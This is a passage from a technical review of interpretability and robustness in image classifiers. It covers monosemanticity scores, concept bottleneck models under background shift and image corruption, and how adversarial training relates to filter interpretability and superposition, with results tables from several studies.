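Both sums run over all pairs of pictures. Here aₙ is the unit's response to picture n, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of pictures n and m according to a separate network. Suppose a unit has a response of 1 to each of two koala pictures and 0.5 to a ruler picture. If the koala pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler picture, the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If the unit stops responding to the ruler, the score rises to 0.9.

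Across 1,000 questions, people agreed with the score 82.8% of the time about which of two units was more focused. Agreement was 56.6% when the two units' scores were nearly equal and 100% when they were far apart. Pach and colleagues used the autoencoder's features to change what a language model wrote about a picture, but they did not test robustness to shift.

Comparing every pair of pictures is slow, so Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, rearranged the formula to need only one pass through the pictures. For 65,536 pictures, this cut the time from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds. Their training loss is then

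loss = usual loss + λ × (1 − average MS)

In an autoencoder attached to a supervised network, an average of 72% of the pictures that activated a feature belonged to one class with this term, up from 15% without it. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used the term to fine-tune classifiers. Applying it directly caused overfitting, so they added a linear layer before the output and applied it there. The best of four values of λ raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.3% to 80.9%, while the other three left it level or slightly lower. CLIP's accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points.

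These experiments measured accuracy only on clean pictures. They show that a network can become more monosemantic without losing that accuracy, but they don't test whether it classifies pictures with fog, sketches or new backgrounds any better. The score could also favour a spurious cue. If the separate network rates two photographs as similar because both show grass, a unit that responds to grass will score well, and training will encourage that response.

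## Does a layer of named concepts help?

The designer of a concept bottleneck model lists its concepts before training, whereas people name a sparse autoencoder's features afterward, if at all. The model then classifies each picture using only its scores for those concepts. In a 2020 test, such models classified birds on new backgrounds much better than an ordinary network did. Newer versions take their concepts from CLIP instead of from human labels, and they do worse on corrupted pictures than a linear probe applied directly to CLIP's features.

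### Concepts first, then the class

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept network gives a picture a score for each concept, such as 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "hooked bill". A small classifier, often a linear one, then predicts the class from those scores alone. The training pictures therefore need a label for every concept as well as for the class.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), who introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained it in three ways. In independent training, the classifier learns from people's concept labels while the concept network learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, the concept network learns first, and the classifier learns from its scores. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce

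loss = class error + λ × (sum of the concept errors)

A small λ lets the scores match their named concepts less closely if this helps to predict the class. Suppose a change to the network lowers the class error by 0.1 but raises the concept errors by 0.5 in total. With λ = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.05, so training favours the change. With λ = 1, the same change raises the loss by 0.4.

### Birds on new backgrounds

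The test used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 attributes, such as the colour of the wings. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out and pasted them onto photographs of places. In training, each species had its own kind of place, so that all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they gave each species a different kind of place. These are the errors in per cent, next to the errors on the original photographs:

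| Model | Original photographs | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17 | 63 |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | 20 | 48 |
| Concept bottleneck, sequential | 24 | 50 |
| Concept bottleneck, independent | 24 | 48 |

The concept models made more mistakes on the original photographs, so better overall classification can't explain their advantage of 13 to 15 points on new backgrounds. Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to attributes being shared between species. In training, robins always appear against one kind of background, but black wings occur in many species and so appear against many kinds. The background is therefore a poor guide to whether a bird has black wings, and the concept network has to learn more from the bird.

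This worked well partly because the researchers assigned the places at random. In nature, species that share an attribute often share a habitat. Most birds with webbed feet live near water, so a concept network trained on ordinary photographs could learn to score "webbed feet" from the water behind the bird.

The concept models were also trained on 112 attribute labels per picture, while the ordinary network was trained only on species labels. As with the part-based classifiers, the extra labels may explain some of the gain. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary network that also predicted the attributes as a side task.

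### Leakage

The bottleneck may still pass information about the background to the classifier, even if every concept has a sensible name. Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose a jointly trained network scores "black wings" at 0.95 for black-winged birds over the sea and 0.85 for black-winged birds over grass. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the classifier can use the difference to tell sea from grass.

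*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested for leakage with pictures of fictional robots. A program draws each robot from parts such as its head, knees and feet, and a known rule uses the parts to assign it one of two types. In one experiment, CLIP rather than people supplied the concept labels for training. The resulting concept model classified 71.9% of the robots correctly. Replacing its concept scores with the true values lowered accuracy to 53.6%, close to guessing.

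CLIP's labels contain errors, so the scores may never have matched the concepts they were named after. To separate this problem from leakage, the researchers also replaced each score with the model's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model marks as present, but accuracy still fell by a similar amount, so much of it had depended on the exact size of the scores. Leakage is the most natural explanation, though some of the drop may have occurred because the classifier was trained on values between 0 and 1 and then given only zeros and ones.

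Leakage can make a classifier less robust because the classifier relies on the decimals in the concept scores. In a new setting, those decimals may change even when a person would still read the score as "black wings: yes".

### A concept missing from the list

The robots also provide a clean test of an unseen condition. Their feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, and the rule depends only on whether the feet are pointy. The training pictures showed six of the ten shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four.

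An ordinary network was 88% accurate on the test. A concept model with a single concept for pointy or flat feet reached 84.5%. Another concept model reached 77.6%. It had a separate concept for each of the six shapes seen in training, which is how annotators who had seen only those robots might have listed them.

Detection errors were only part of the problem. When Skirzyński and colleagues gave the classifiers the true value of every concept, the model with six foot concepts was right on 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with new feet, because all six concepts were correctly "absent" for a new shape. The model with a single foot concept was right on 93% and 91%. This broader concept is as easy for people to name as the narrower ones, but it also covers shapes that the designer did not foresee.

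Some newer designs give the classifier extra information about the picture, for example by representing each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score. With the six concepts about feet, two of these designs reached about 86% and a third reached 74%, all below the ordinary network. Extra information can therefore make up for some of what a concept list lacks, but it makes the classifier's decisions harder to interpret.

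Another risk is that the more concepts a model uses, the more likely it is to get at least one wrong. The same researchers trained models to check completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for whether each row, column and block is correct. If each concept detector independently errs 1% of the time, 24% of boards (1 − 0.99²⁷) have at least one wrong concept. At a 3% error rate, 56% do. When the researchers lowered the resolution of the pictures, each detector lost only a few percentage points of accuracy, but the share of boards with a wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

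The concept models still handled the blurry boards far better than an ordinary network. When the models could skip boards but had to be 99% accurate on the ones they answered, the basic concept model answered 59% and the ordinary network 4%. A Sudoku board is an ideal case for a bottleneck because the 27 concepts determine the answer completely, whereas no list of attributes determines whether a photograph shows a cow.

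### Concepts from words and image crops

Labelling 112 attributes on thousands of pictures is expensive, so most recent designs start from CLIP and keep its image network frozen. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to pictures and phrases that go together. A designer can score a picture for "long neck" by multiplying the picture's embedding and the phrase's embedding number by number and adding up the products, without any labelled pictures of long necks.

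Label-free concept bottleneck models get their concept names from a language model and learn weights that turn CLIP's embedding into a score for each concept. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) reproduces the requests that designers send to the language model. They ask for the features that matter most for recognising a class, the broader categories it belongs to, and the things people commonly see around it. For a tench, a freshwater fish, the example answer to the last request includes a pond, a net and a rod. The method therefore deliberately includes likely spurious cues among the concepts, and the classifier can rely on "a pond" just as the cow classifier relied on its grass filter.

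Post-hoc concept bottleneck models use CLIP's text embeddings as concept directions. If labelled examples exist, the models can instead use the direction that best separates pictures with an attribute from pictures without it.

A design called DCBM uses image crops as concepts instead of words. A segmentation program cuts the training photographs into pieces, and a clustering step groups pieces with similar embeddings. One crop from each group, perhaps a bird's head or part of a fence, serves as a concept. A person can look at the crop but has to decide what to call it.

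### Three concept models on damaged pictures

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested all three designs on ImageNet and CUB, using the same frozen CLIP network. They trained the models only on clean pictures, then applied ten corruptions at five severities to the test pictures. Four corruptions came from ImageNet-C: motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog. The other six imitate camera or lens faults, such as dead pixels, missing rows and dust.

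The table gives accuracies in per cent. The corrupted scores are averages over the ten corruptions at the middle severity. The models in the last two rows have no concept layer. One uses CLIP to match pictures to class names without further training, and the other is a linear probe on CLIP's embeddings.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
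| DCBM (image crops) | 69.8 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 35.1 |
| Label-free | 75.5 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 39.7 |
| Post-hoc | 72.0 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| CLIP with class names | 68.3 | 50.7 | 55.4 | 41.0 |
| Linear probe | 79.7 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 59.1 |

The linear probe beat every concept model in every column. On each data set's corrupted pictures, even CLIP with class names beat two of the three concept models.

Accuracy fell much more at the highest severity, especially with Gaussian noise. At that severity, the noise cut the label-free model's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 9% and DCBM's accuracy on CUB from 76% to 3%.

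To find where the damage occurred, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues ran clean and corrupted versions of each picture through the models. They compared the two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. At the highest severity on ImageNet, the average similarity was at least 0.59 for every corruption. But the concept with the highest standardised score changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet pictures, depending on the model, and in 89% to 100% of CUB pictures. On average, fewer than two of the top five concepts stayed in the top five.

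Small changes can have this effect, as with an image of a sulphur-crested cockatoo in DCBM. The model converts its 2,048 raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so each is tiny. Randomly deleting pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. Before classification, the model subtracts each score's average and divides the result by the score's usual spread, which was 0.00003 for this concept. On that scale, the score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model labelled the cockatoo an American egret.

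### How much of the damage comes from the concept layer?

The researchers conclude that corruption mostly preserves the embedding's direction and scrambles the concepts. The contrast between 0.59 and 91% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because cosine similarity and changes of rank are very different measures. For example, two pictures with the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99 ÷ 101 = 0.98. If the average embedding is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. The concept models also subtract averages before they classify. If CLIP's embeddings share a large component, a corrupted picture can keep a high cosine similarity and still lose what distinguishes a cockatoo from an egret.

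The loss of accuracy is a better measure of whether the concept layer helps. On ImageNet at the middle severity, the linear probe lost 23.0 points and the concept models lost between 22.3 and 24.7. The probe has no concept layer, so almost all of the loss on ImageNet probably comes from the embedding. On CUB, the probe lost 22.3 points, the post-hoc model 26.9, the label-free model 35.4 and DCBM 40.7, so the concept layer seems to add to the loss there. This is consistent with the difficulty of the task, since telling similar birds apart depends on small details of a few attributes.

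Concept rankings can also change while the labels stay mostly correct. In further tests on CIFAR-10, mild fog changed DCBM's top concept in 67% of pictures, but accuracy fell only from about 95% to 93%. Many concepts contribute to each decision, so a different mixture can produce the same label. A person who reads the top concept as the reason for the label would get a different reason for most pictures once fog was added.

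### Keeping the most stable concepts

The damage was uneven across concepts, and the researchers tried to exploit this. For each concept they measured

shift = average of |score on the corrupted picture − score on the clean picture|

over training pictures, all ten corruptions and all five severities. Most of DCBM's concepts had a shift of around 0.05, but the least stable reached about 0.12. The team removed the concepts with the largest shifts and retrained the classifier on clean pictures. As a control, it also retrained classifiers on random sets of the same size. The table shows the change in accuracy on corrupted pictures, in percentage points, compared with the full set of concepts:

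| Data and model | Concepts kept | Most stable | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet, label-free | 3,600 of 4,589 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet, post-hoc | 3,600 of 4,589 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| CUB, DCBM | 256 of 1,024 | +9.5 | −1.7 |
| CUB, label-free | 206 of 329 | +3.2 | −1.2 |
| CUB, post-hoc | 84 of 112 | +1.8 | −2.1 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points, except for the post-hoc model on CUB, where it fell by 1.6. Random sets of concepts did worse than the full set at every size the team tried, so the gains came from choosing stable concepts, not from using fewer.

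The ranking used the same corruptions as the test, although on different pictures. The team therefore repeated the ranking without one corruption and tested the model on the one left out. The gains shrank to between 0.4 and 1.2 points on ImageNet and between 1.0 and 9.0 on CUB. This test is still slightly generous, because all ten corruptions had influenced how many concepts the team kept.

Pruning improved DCBM's accuracy a lot, but mostly by fixing a weakness that the linear probe did not have. Even after pruning, DCBM scored 44.6% on corrupted CUB pictures, against 59.1% for the probe.

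DCBM's crops help explain what makes a concept stable. The most stable concepts came from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the least stable came from small, thin slivers. Shrinking the crops behind stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side and recomputing their embeddings raised the median shift from 0.044 to 0.106. With 200 concepts, DCBM's stable set beat a random set by 4.7 points, and choosing crops by size alone gave 2.5 of those points.

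In DCBM, more stable concepts may also be more interpretable, because a sharp crop is probably easier to name than a blurry sliver. But the label-free concepts also differ in stability, even though they all have names. Similarly, people could describe the Gabor filters equally well, but corruptions affected some filters more than others.

The corruptions are simulated, and the experiments used only one version of CLIP. None of the tests changed the link between class and background, which is where the theoretical case for a concept layer is strongest. Fog affects "webbed feet" and "a pond" alike, and a concept that is stable under noise can still be useless in a new place.

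### A matched comparison with generated pictures

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared a concept model with an ordinary classifier built on the same pretrained ResNet-50. They tested both on pictures from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The generator let them change the pictures in two ways. A geometric change adds noise to the generator's list, which alters the picture gradually. A semantic change flips a chosen number of concepts, such as a bird's crown colour, inside the generator before it draws the picture.

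The researchers used only pictures that both classifiers initially labelled the same way. They then counted how often each classifier changed its label. RIVAL-10, their other data set besides CUB, has ten easily separated classes and 18 attributes. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed:

| Change to the picture | CUB, ordinary | CUB, concept | RIVAL-10, ordinary | RIVAL-10, concept |
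|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.1 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise of 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise of 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7 | 80.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

On CUB, the concept model changed its label more often than the other model in all nine tests, including three not shown here. Only the difference for five flipped concepts remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running nine tests. On RIVAL-10, both models changed their labels too rarely for the comparison to be informative.

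In these tests, a classifier may be right to change its label. If the generator flips 10 of a bird's 15 concepts, the new picture arguably shows another species. The results for geometric noise are easier to interpret, but strong noise could also turn one species into another.

The researchers made RIVAL-10 harder by adding classes that resemble the original ten. With ten added classes and noise of 0.3, the ordinary ResNet-50 changed 8.0% of its labels and the concept model 6.1%. They suggest that concept layers are most useful when classes are similar. But the concept model was less stable than the ordinary one on CUB, which consists entirely of similar birds. It was also less stable in the same RIVAL-10 test when they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, another convolutional network. The ordinary classifier then changed 6.7% of its labels and the concept model 10.0%.

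Adding concepts had no consistent effect either. With ten concepts flipped, the concept model was slightly more stable than the ordinary one when the list had 27 concepts (9.3% against 9.4%) but less stable when it had 36 (3.1% against 2.7%).

### Guarantees and attacks

Random changes give no guarantee about other changes of the same size. The researchers therefore also used randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the generator's list many times and takes the most common label. If that label is common enough, one can prove that no change smaller than a radius R alters the vote:

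R = (σ ÷ 2) × (z(p₁) − z(p₂))

Here σ is the noise strength, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of votes for the two leading labels, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 84% and 16%, z is about 1 and −1, so R is about 0.1. On CUB at this noise level, the average radius was 0.103 for the ordinary classifier and 0.092 for the concept model. The method could almost never guarantee that a CUB label would stay the same if even one concept was flipped, whichever model the researchers used.

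Attacks gave a different result. The concept model did better than the ordinary classifier when an attacker could slightly change the generator's list, but worse when the attacker could change the generator's concepts by the same amount. With changes to the list, the concept model kept the right label on 23.5% of pictures and the ordinary classifier on 8%. With changes to the concepts, the figures were 41% and 44%. Under a weaker attack, the concept model kept the right label on 37.5% of pictures, compared with 29.5% for the ordinary classifier, when the list was changed, and on 60.5%, compared with 72%, when the concepts were changed.

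### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about how well concept models withstand attacks on pixels. *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) found that concept models, especially sequentially trained ones, were more accurate than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks. It attributed this to the bottleneck filtering out information not needed for the class. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes to a picture could flip the concepts a model predicted for it.

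Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that Rasheed and colleagues looked at the final class, while Sinha and colleagues looked at the concepts. Suppose an attack changes "hooked bill" and "red crown" from present to absent, but the remaining attributes still favour the right species. The model succeeds on the first measure and fails on the second, and both results are correct.

This account is plausible, and the foggy CIFAR-10 pictures show the same pattern without an attacker. But the 2026 experiments don't test it directly, because they change the generator's inputs instead of pixels and use post-hoc concept models instead of sequentially trained ones. Even if the account is right, a practical problem remains, because a classifier that gets the class right but the concepts wrong is robust yet gives a doctor or a birdwatcher a false explanation.

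### Adapting the concepts to new conditions

Some researchers accept that concept scores will shift and try to correct them after deployment. In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2025) use unlabelled pictures from the new setting to update both the concept directions and the final classifier. They report that this raised accuracy by up to 28% and brought the concept models level with classifiers that have no concept layer.

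Matching the performance of ordinary classifiers is useful to someone who needs readable decisions, but it isn't evidence that named concepts make a model robust. The method also needs pictures from the new setting, so it can't help with the first foggy picture a classifier receives. And once the direction for "black wings" has moved, somebody has to check that it still matches black wings. Pruning avoids these difficulties because it fixes the concepts before deployment.

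### Concepts in hyperbolic space

Uyterlinde and colleagues change how a picture activates a concept. They use a relative of CLIP that places pictures and phrases in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. This suits concepts that branch like a tree, with "animal" near the centre and "dog" farther out. Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and more general concepts have wider cones. A picture activates a concept by

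activation = max(0, η − φ ÷ ω)

where φ is the picture's angle from the middle of the cone, ω is half the cone's width and η sets how strict the test is. Take a cone with a half-width of 30 degrees and η = 1.2. A picture at 24 degrees gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a picture at 40 degrees gives 0. A picture that moves slightly within a wide cone will keep the concept active.

The researchers measured stability on CIFAR-100-C, a version of CIFAR-100 with 15 corruptions, by dividing the number of concepts active in both the clean and the corrupted picture by the number active in either. The hyperbolic model's average stayed above 0.7 even at the highest severity, and was about 0.35 higher than a label-free model's.

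This measure could overstate the benefit. If the same 50 concepts were active for every picture, the overlap would always be 1, but the concepts would carry no information. The researchers removed roughly the most general fifth of the concepts and gave both models the same average number of active ones. These steps reduce the problem but don't rule it out. Measuring the overlap between clean pictures of different classes would show how much of the stability comes from concepts that are nearly always active.

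The hyperbolic model was more accurate than the label-free model on pictures with 13 of the 15 corruptions. It was also more accurate on clean pictures, at 72.2% against 67.9% or 69.5% for label-free models, depending on the network underneath. Its lead on corrupted pictures may therefore come from being a better classifier in general, rather than from losing less accuracy under corruption. A linear probe on the same hyperbolic network reached 76.3% on clean pictures, so using the more stable concepts still lowered accuracy by about four points.

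## Does training for robustness make filters more interpretable?

The experiments described so far made features more interpretable and then measured robustness. Researchers have also done the reverse, training networks to withstand adversarial attacks and then examining what they had learned. Pictures of how these networks respond to each pixel look much more meaningful to people than those from ordinary networks. There is less evidence that the individual filters are easier to interpret, and in several tests these networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did.

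### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a small average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered every picture:

minimum over weights θ of the average over pictures of [maximum over allowed changes δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

Training alternates between the two parts. PGD searches for the most harmful change to each picture under the current weights, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. This takes longer than ordinary training because PGD must find new changes whenever the weights are updated. The changes are usually restricted by either an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value separately, or an ℓ2 limit, which caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares.

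*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to explain why training for robustness changes which features a classifier relies on. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each only slightly related to the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right label and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √10,000 = 0.01, so it points to the right label 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary classifier will use it.

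An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, which is still right 95% of the time. Adversarial training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and loses almost five points of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under this attack, so a robust classifier must lose some clean accuracy.

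One reason to expect robust networks to be easier to interpret is that people would probably notice one strong feature and miss 10,000 faint ones. But a strong feature is not necessarily stable. In the cow example, grass also matched the label 95% of the time in training. An attacker limited to tiny changes cannot turn a meadow into a beach, so training against such attacks may not stop a network from relying on grass.

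### Gradients that look meaningful

The first evidence came from input gradients, which show how much a slight change to each pixel would change the loss. When Tsipras and colleagues displayed these gradients as pictures, those of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object. The researchers also ran attacks that were allowed to change the image much more than the attacks used in training. The altered images looked like noisy copies of the originals when the target was an ordinary network, but often looked like pictures of another class when it was an adversarially trained one.

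Like adversarial training, randomised smoothing can produce this effect, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* The method makes a classifier robust by having it vote over noisy copies of the picture. But more robustness does not always make the gradients look more natural. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), a measure of how natural they look rose with robustness on CIFAR-10 up to an intermediate level, then fell.

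The effect also works in reverse. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look meaningful, which made the classifiers significantly more robust to attack.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, points out that most of the early claims rested on researchers looking at pictures, and that a proper test would need human subjects. But even if human subjects found a network's gradients meaningful, that would not prove its filters are interpretable, because a gradient describes the whole network rather than its filters. For example, Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, which removed most of its concept detectors, but the network's gradients would stay the same if the next layer reversed the rotation.

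### Testing single units on people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested how well people could interpret single units in nine networks, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

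The example pictures were either photographs or images synthesised to activate the unit as strongly as possible. With synthesised images, people did substantially better on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and significantly better than on every other network except GoogLeNet. With photographs, scores were about 80% for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not significant.

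The program synthesises an image by following the unit's gradient, and adversarial training makes gradients less noisy. The gain with synthesised images may therefore come from better pictures of the units rather than from units responding to clearer patterns. Photographs helped people more than synthesised images did in every network, and if the units responded to much clearer patterns, people should have done better with photographs too.

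This comparison included only one adversarially trained network and only the easiest version of the task, which used the two photographs that activated the unit most and least. When the researchers chose less extreme photographs for two other networks, people's scores fell sharply. That harder test left out the adversarially trained network, so its units could still be easier to understand on ordinary pictures.

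Leavitt and Morcos found that PGD training raised class selectivity, but a selective unit need not respond to anything people can name.

### The weights of 71 robust networks

In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) directly examined the weights of 71 publicly available networks that other researchers had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, and compared them with those of ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The robust networks had about 616 million 3 × 3 grids of weights in total, each connecting one incoming feature map to one outgoing map.

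The robust networks had less sparse, more diverse and more orthogonal filters than the ordinary networks. Sparsity is the share of grids whose weights are all close to zero and which therefore contribute almost nothing. Diversity is higher when the grids differ from one another in many ways instead of being variations on one pattern. A single pattern accounted for 67% of the variation among ordinary grids, while variation among robust grids was spread more evenly. Orthogonality is higher when the filters in a layer overlap less, which makes their feature maps less redundant.

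The size of the difference depended heavily on the data set. The last column measures how far apart the two groups of filters were, with 0 meaning no difference, and the other columns give average accuracies in per cent:

| Data set | Clean, ordinary | Clean, robust | Under attack, robust | Filter difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 56.7 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7 | 62.2 | 29.0 | 0.16 |
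| ImageNet | 78.5 | 60.7 | 30.8 | 0.01 |

On ImageNet the difference almost disappeared, although the robust networks still classified nearly a third of pictures correctly under attack. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the CIFAR networks may be too large for their task. They had about 9 million grids on average, against 2 million for the ImageNet networks. Adversarial training may use many grids that ordinary training leaves unused. Ordinary ImageNet networks also had diverse filters without being robust, so the researchers conclude that good filters by these measures are not enough for robustness.

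Ordinary and robust networks differed most in the first layer and the deepest ones. In the deepest layers of one CIFAR-10 network, ordinary filters mostly resembled simple blurs, while robust ones had more structure. In the first layer, ordinary networks had varied filters, but almost all the robust networks had many filters that only add up the colour values at a single pixel. These filters can erase small changes when the next step sets low totals to zero. The first-layer result applies only to the CIFAR networks, because the study excluded the larger filters in the first layer of the ImageNet networks.

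None of this measures whether people can name what a filter matches. A filter that responds to the colour of one pixel is easy to describe, but a diverse layer may not be. Layers with random weights are nearly as diverse as possible, and nobody could name their patterns.

### How shared units could help an attacker

Superposition, in which features share units, could explain why interpretability and resistance to attack would go together. Features that share units overlap, so activating one slightly changes the reading of another. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "wheel" by 0.1. If an ordinary picture fully activates three of them, they add 0.3 to the wheel reading, so the network can learn to ignore readings below 0.4. But an attacker who raises all 100 by only 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is enough to make the network detect a wheel.

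The attacker could also raise only the wheel feature. With a total change of size 0.5, this raises the reading by 0.5, while the best mixture of all 101 features raises it by 0.71. In this example, superposition makes the attack stronger but isn't required for it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea in a simplified version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, which Zhang and colleagues also used to study wrong labels. The network is trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When each feature is active less often, the network stores more of them. Across 30 networks, those that stored more features per unit were generally more vulnerable to attack. Changing how often features are active also changes the data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it.

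After training against attacks, the same networks stored fewer features per unit, and in one comparison the average overlap between features was about half as large. They were also often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of features matters too. For example, vulnerability dipped when features shared space in opposite pairs. If wheels push a unit up and legs push it down, activating legs only lowers the wheel reading, and the network sets any negative result to zero. An attacker therefore has little to exploit, even though the unit is polysemantic.

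For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet to resist ℓ2 attacks of different strengths. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they attached sparse autoencoders and measured how well a fixed number of active features could reconstruct each layer's activations. Reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition. PGD attacks raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by changing many features at once. The weaker FGSM attacks raised it only to 128.

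Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other explanation for the better reconstruction, but adversarial training might make a layer's responses vary in fewer ways. That would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features share units. The researchers also had no way to reduce superposition in a real network, so their ResNet-18 experiments changed only robustness. The experiments don't show that reducing superposition would make a real network more robust.

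### Dropping the weak features

Adversarial training might reduce superposition by making a network store fewer features. Elimadi (2026) tested this in the same kind of toy network in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. When features had equal strength, adversarially trained networks dropped more of them than ordinary networks did at all four activity levels tested.

Elimadi then strengthened 30 features by multiplying their values by 6 and weakened the other 70 by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every activity level. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two levels where features were active least often.

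The strength of the attack largely explains why the result is so clean. The attacker could change each input by 10% of the average input's length. When features are active 10% of the time, that is about 0.9, while an active weak feature has a value of only about 0.19. The attacker can therefore erase or fake any weak feature, and the network loses little by ignoring them all. An active strong feature has a value of about 5.7, which the attacker can change by only a sixth. Real features probably don't divide so neatly into strong and weak.

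Even in this clean case, the 30 remaining features have to share 20 units. Training also dropped features because they were weak, not because they were hard to interpret. Fine fur texture, for example, is easy to name but may be weak enough for an attacker to erase, while a large area of grass is probably strong.

### Reservations about superposition

In their September 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has shown how common or necessary this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. They consider autoencoder reconstruction an uncertain measure of superposition because nobody has ruled out other influences on it.

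Results differed in work by Bereska and colleagues (2025), described by Shi and colleagues, which estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over an autoencoder's features. As networks became more robust, that number rose for simple tasks in networks with spare capacity and fell for hard tasks or small networks. Gavrikov and Keuper's CIFAR results fit this pattern, since adversarial training left fewer filters unused in networks that were large for their task.

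Stevinson and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest control in the review. In an artificial task, they gave a layer as many units as there were classes, so that no directions had to overlap, and all 1,000 attacks failed. But a wider layer also has more capacity, so the experiment doesn't show how less overlap would affect a layer of fixed size.

Less superposition also doesn't necessarily make single filters interpretable. Shi and colleagues point out that even features with completely separate directions can produce polysemantic units if those directions don't line up with the units, as in the rotated AlexNet.

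### New photographs and changed backgrounds

All these results concern small computed changes. For new photographs, Taori and colleagues found almost no relationship between resistance to PGD attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Relative to their clean accuracy, adversarially trained networks did best on the video tests, where neighbouring frames differ only slightly. They averaged +4.9 points of effective robustness on the second video data set, but those built on ResNet-50 were 0.7 points less accurate under shift than the ordinary ResNet-50.

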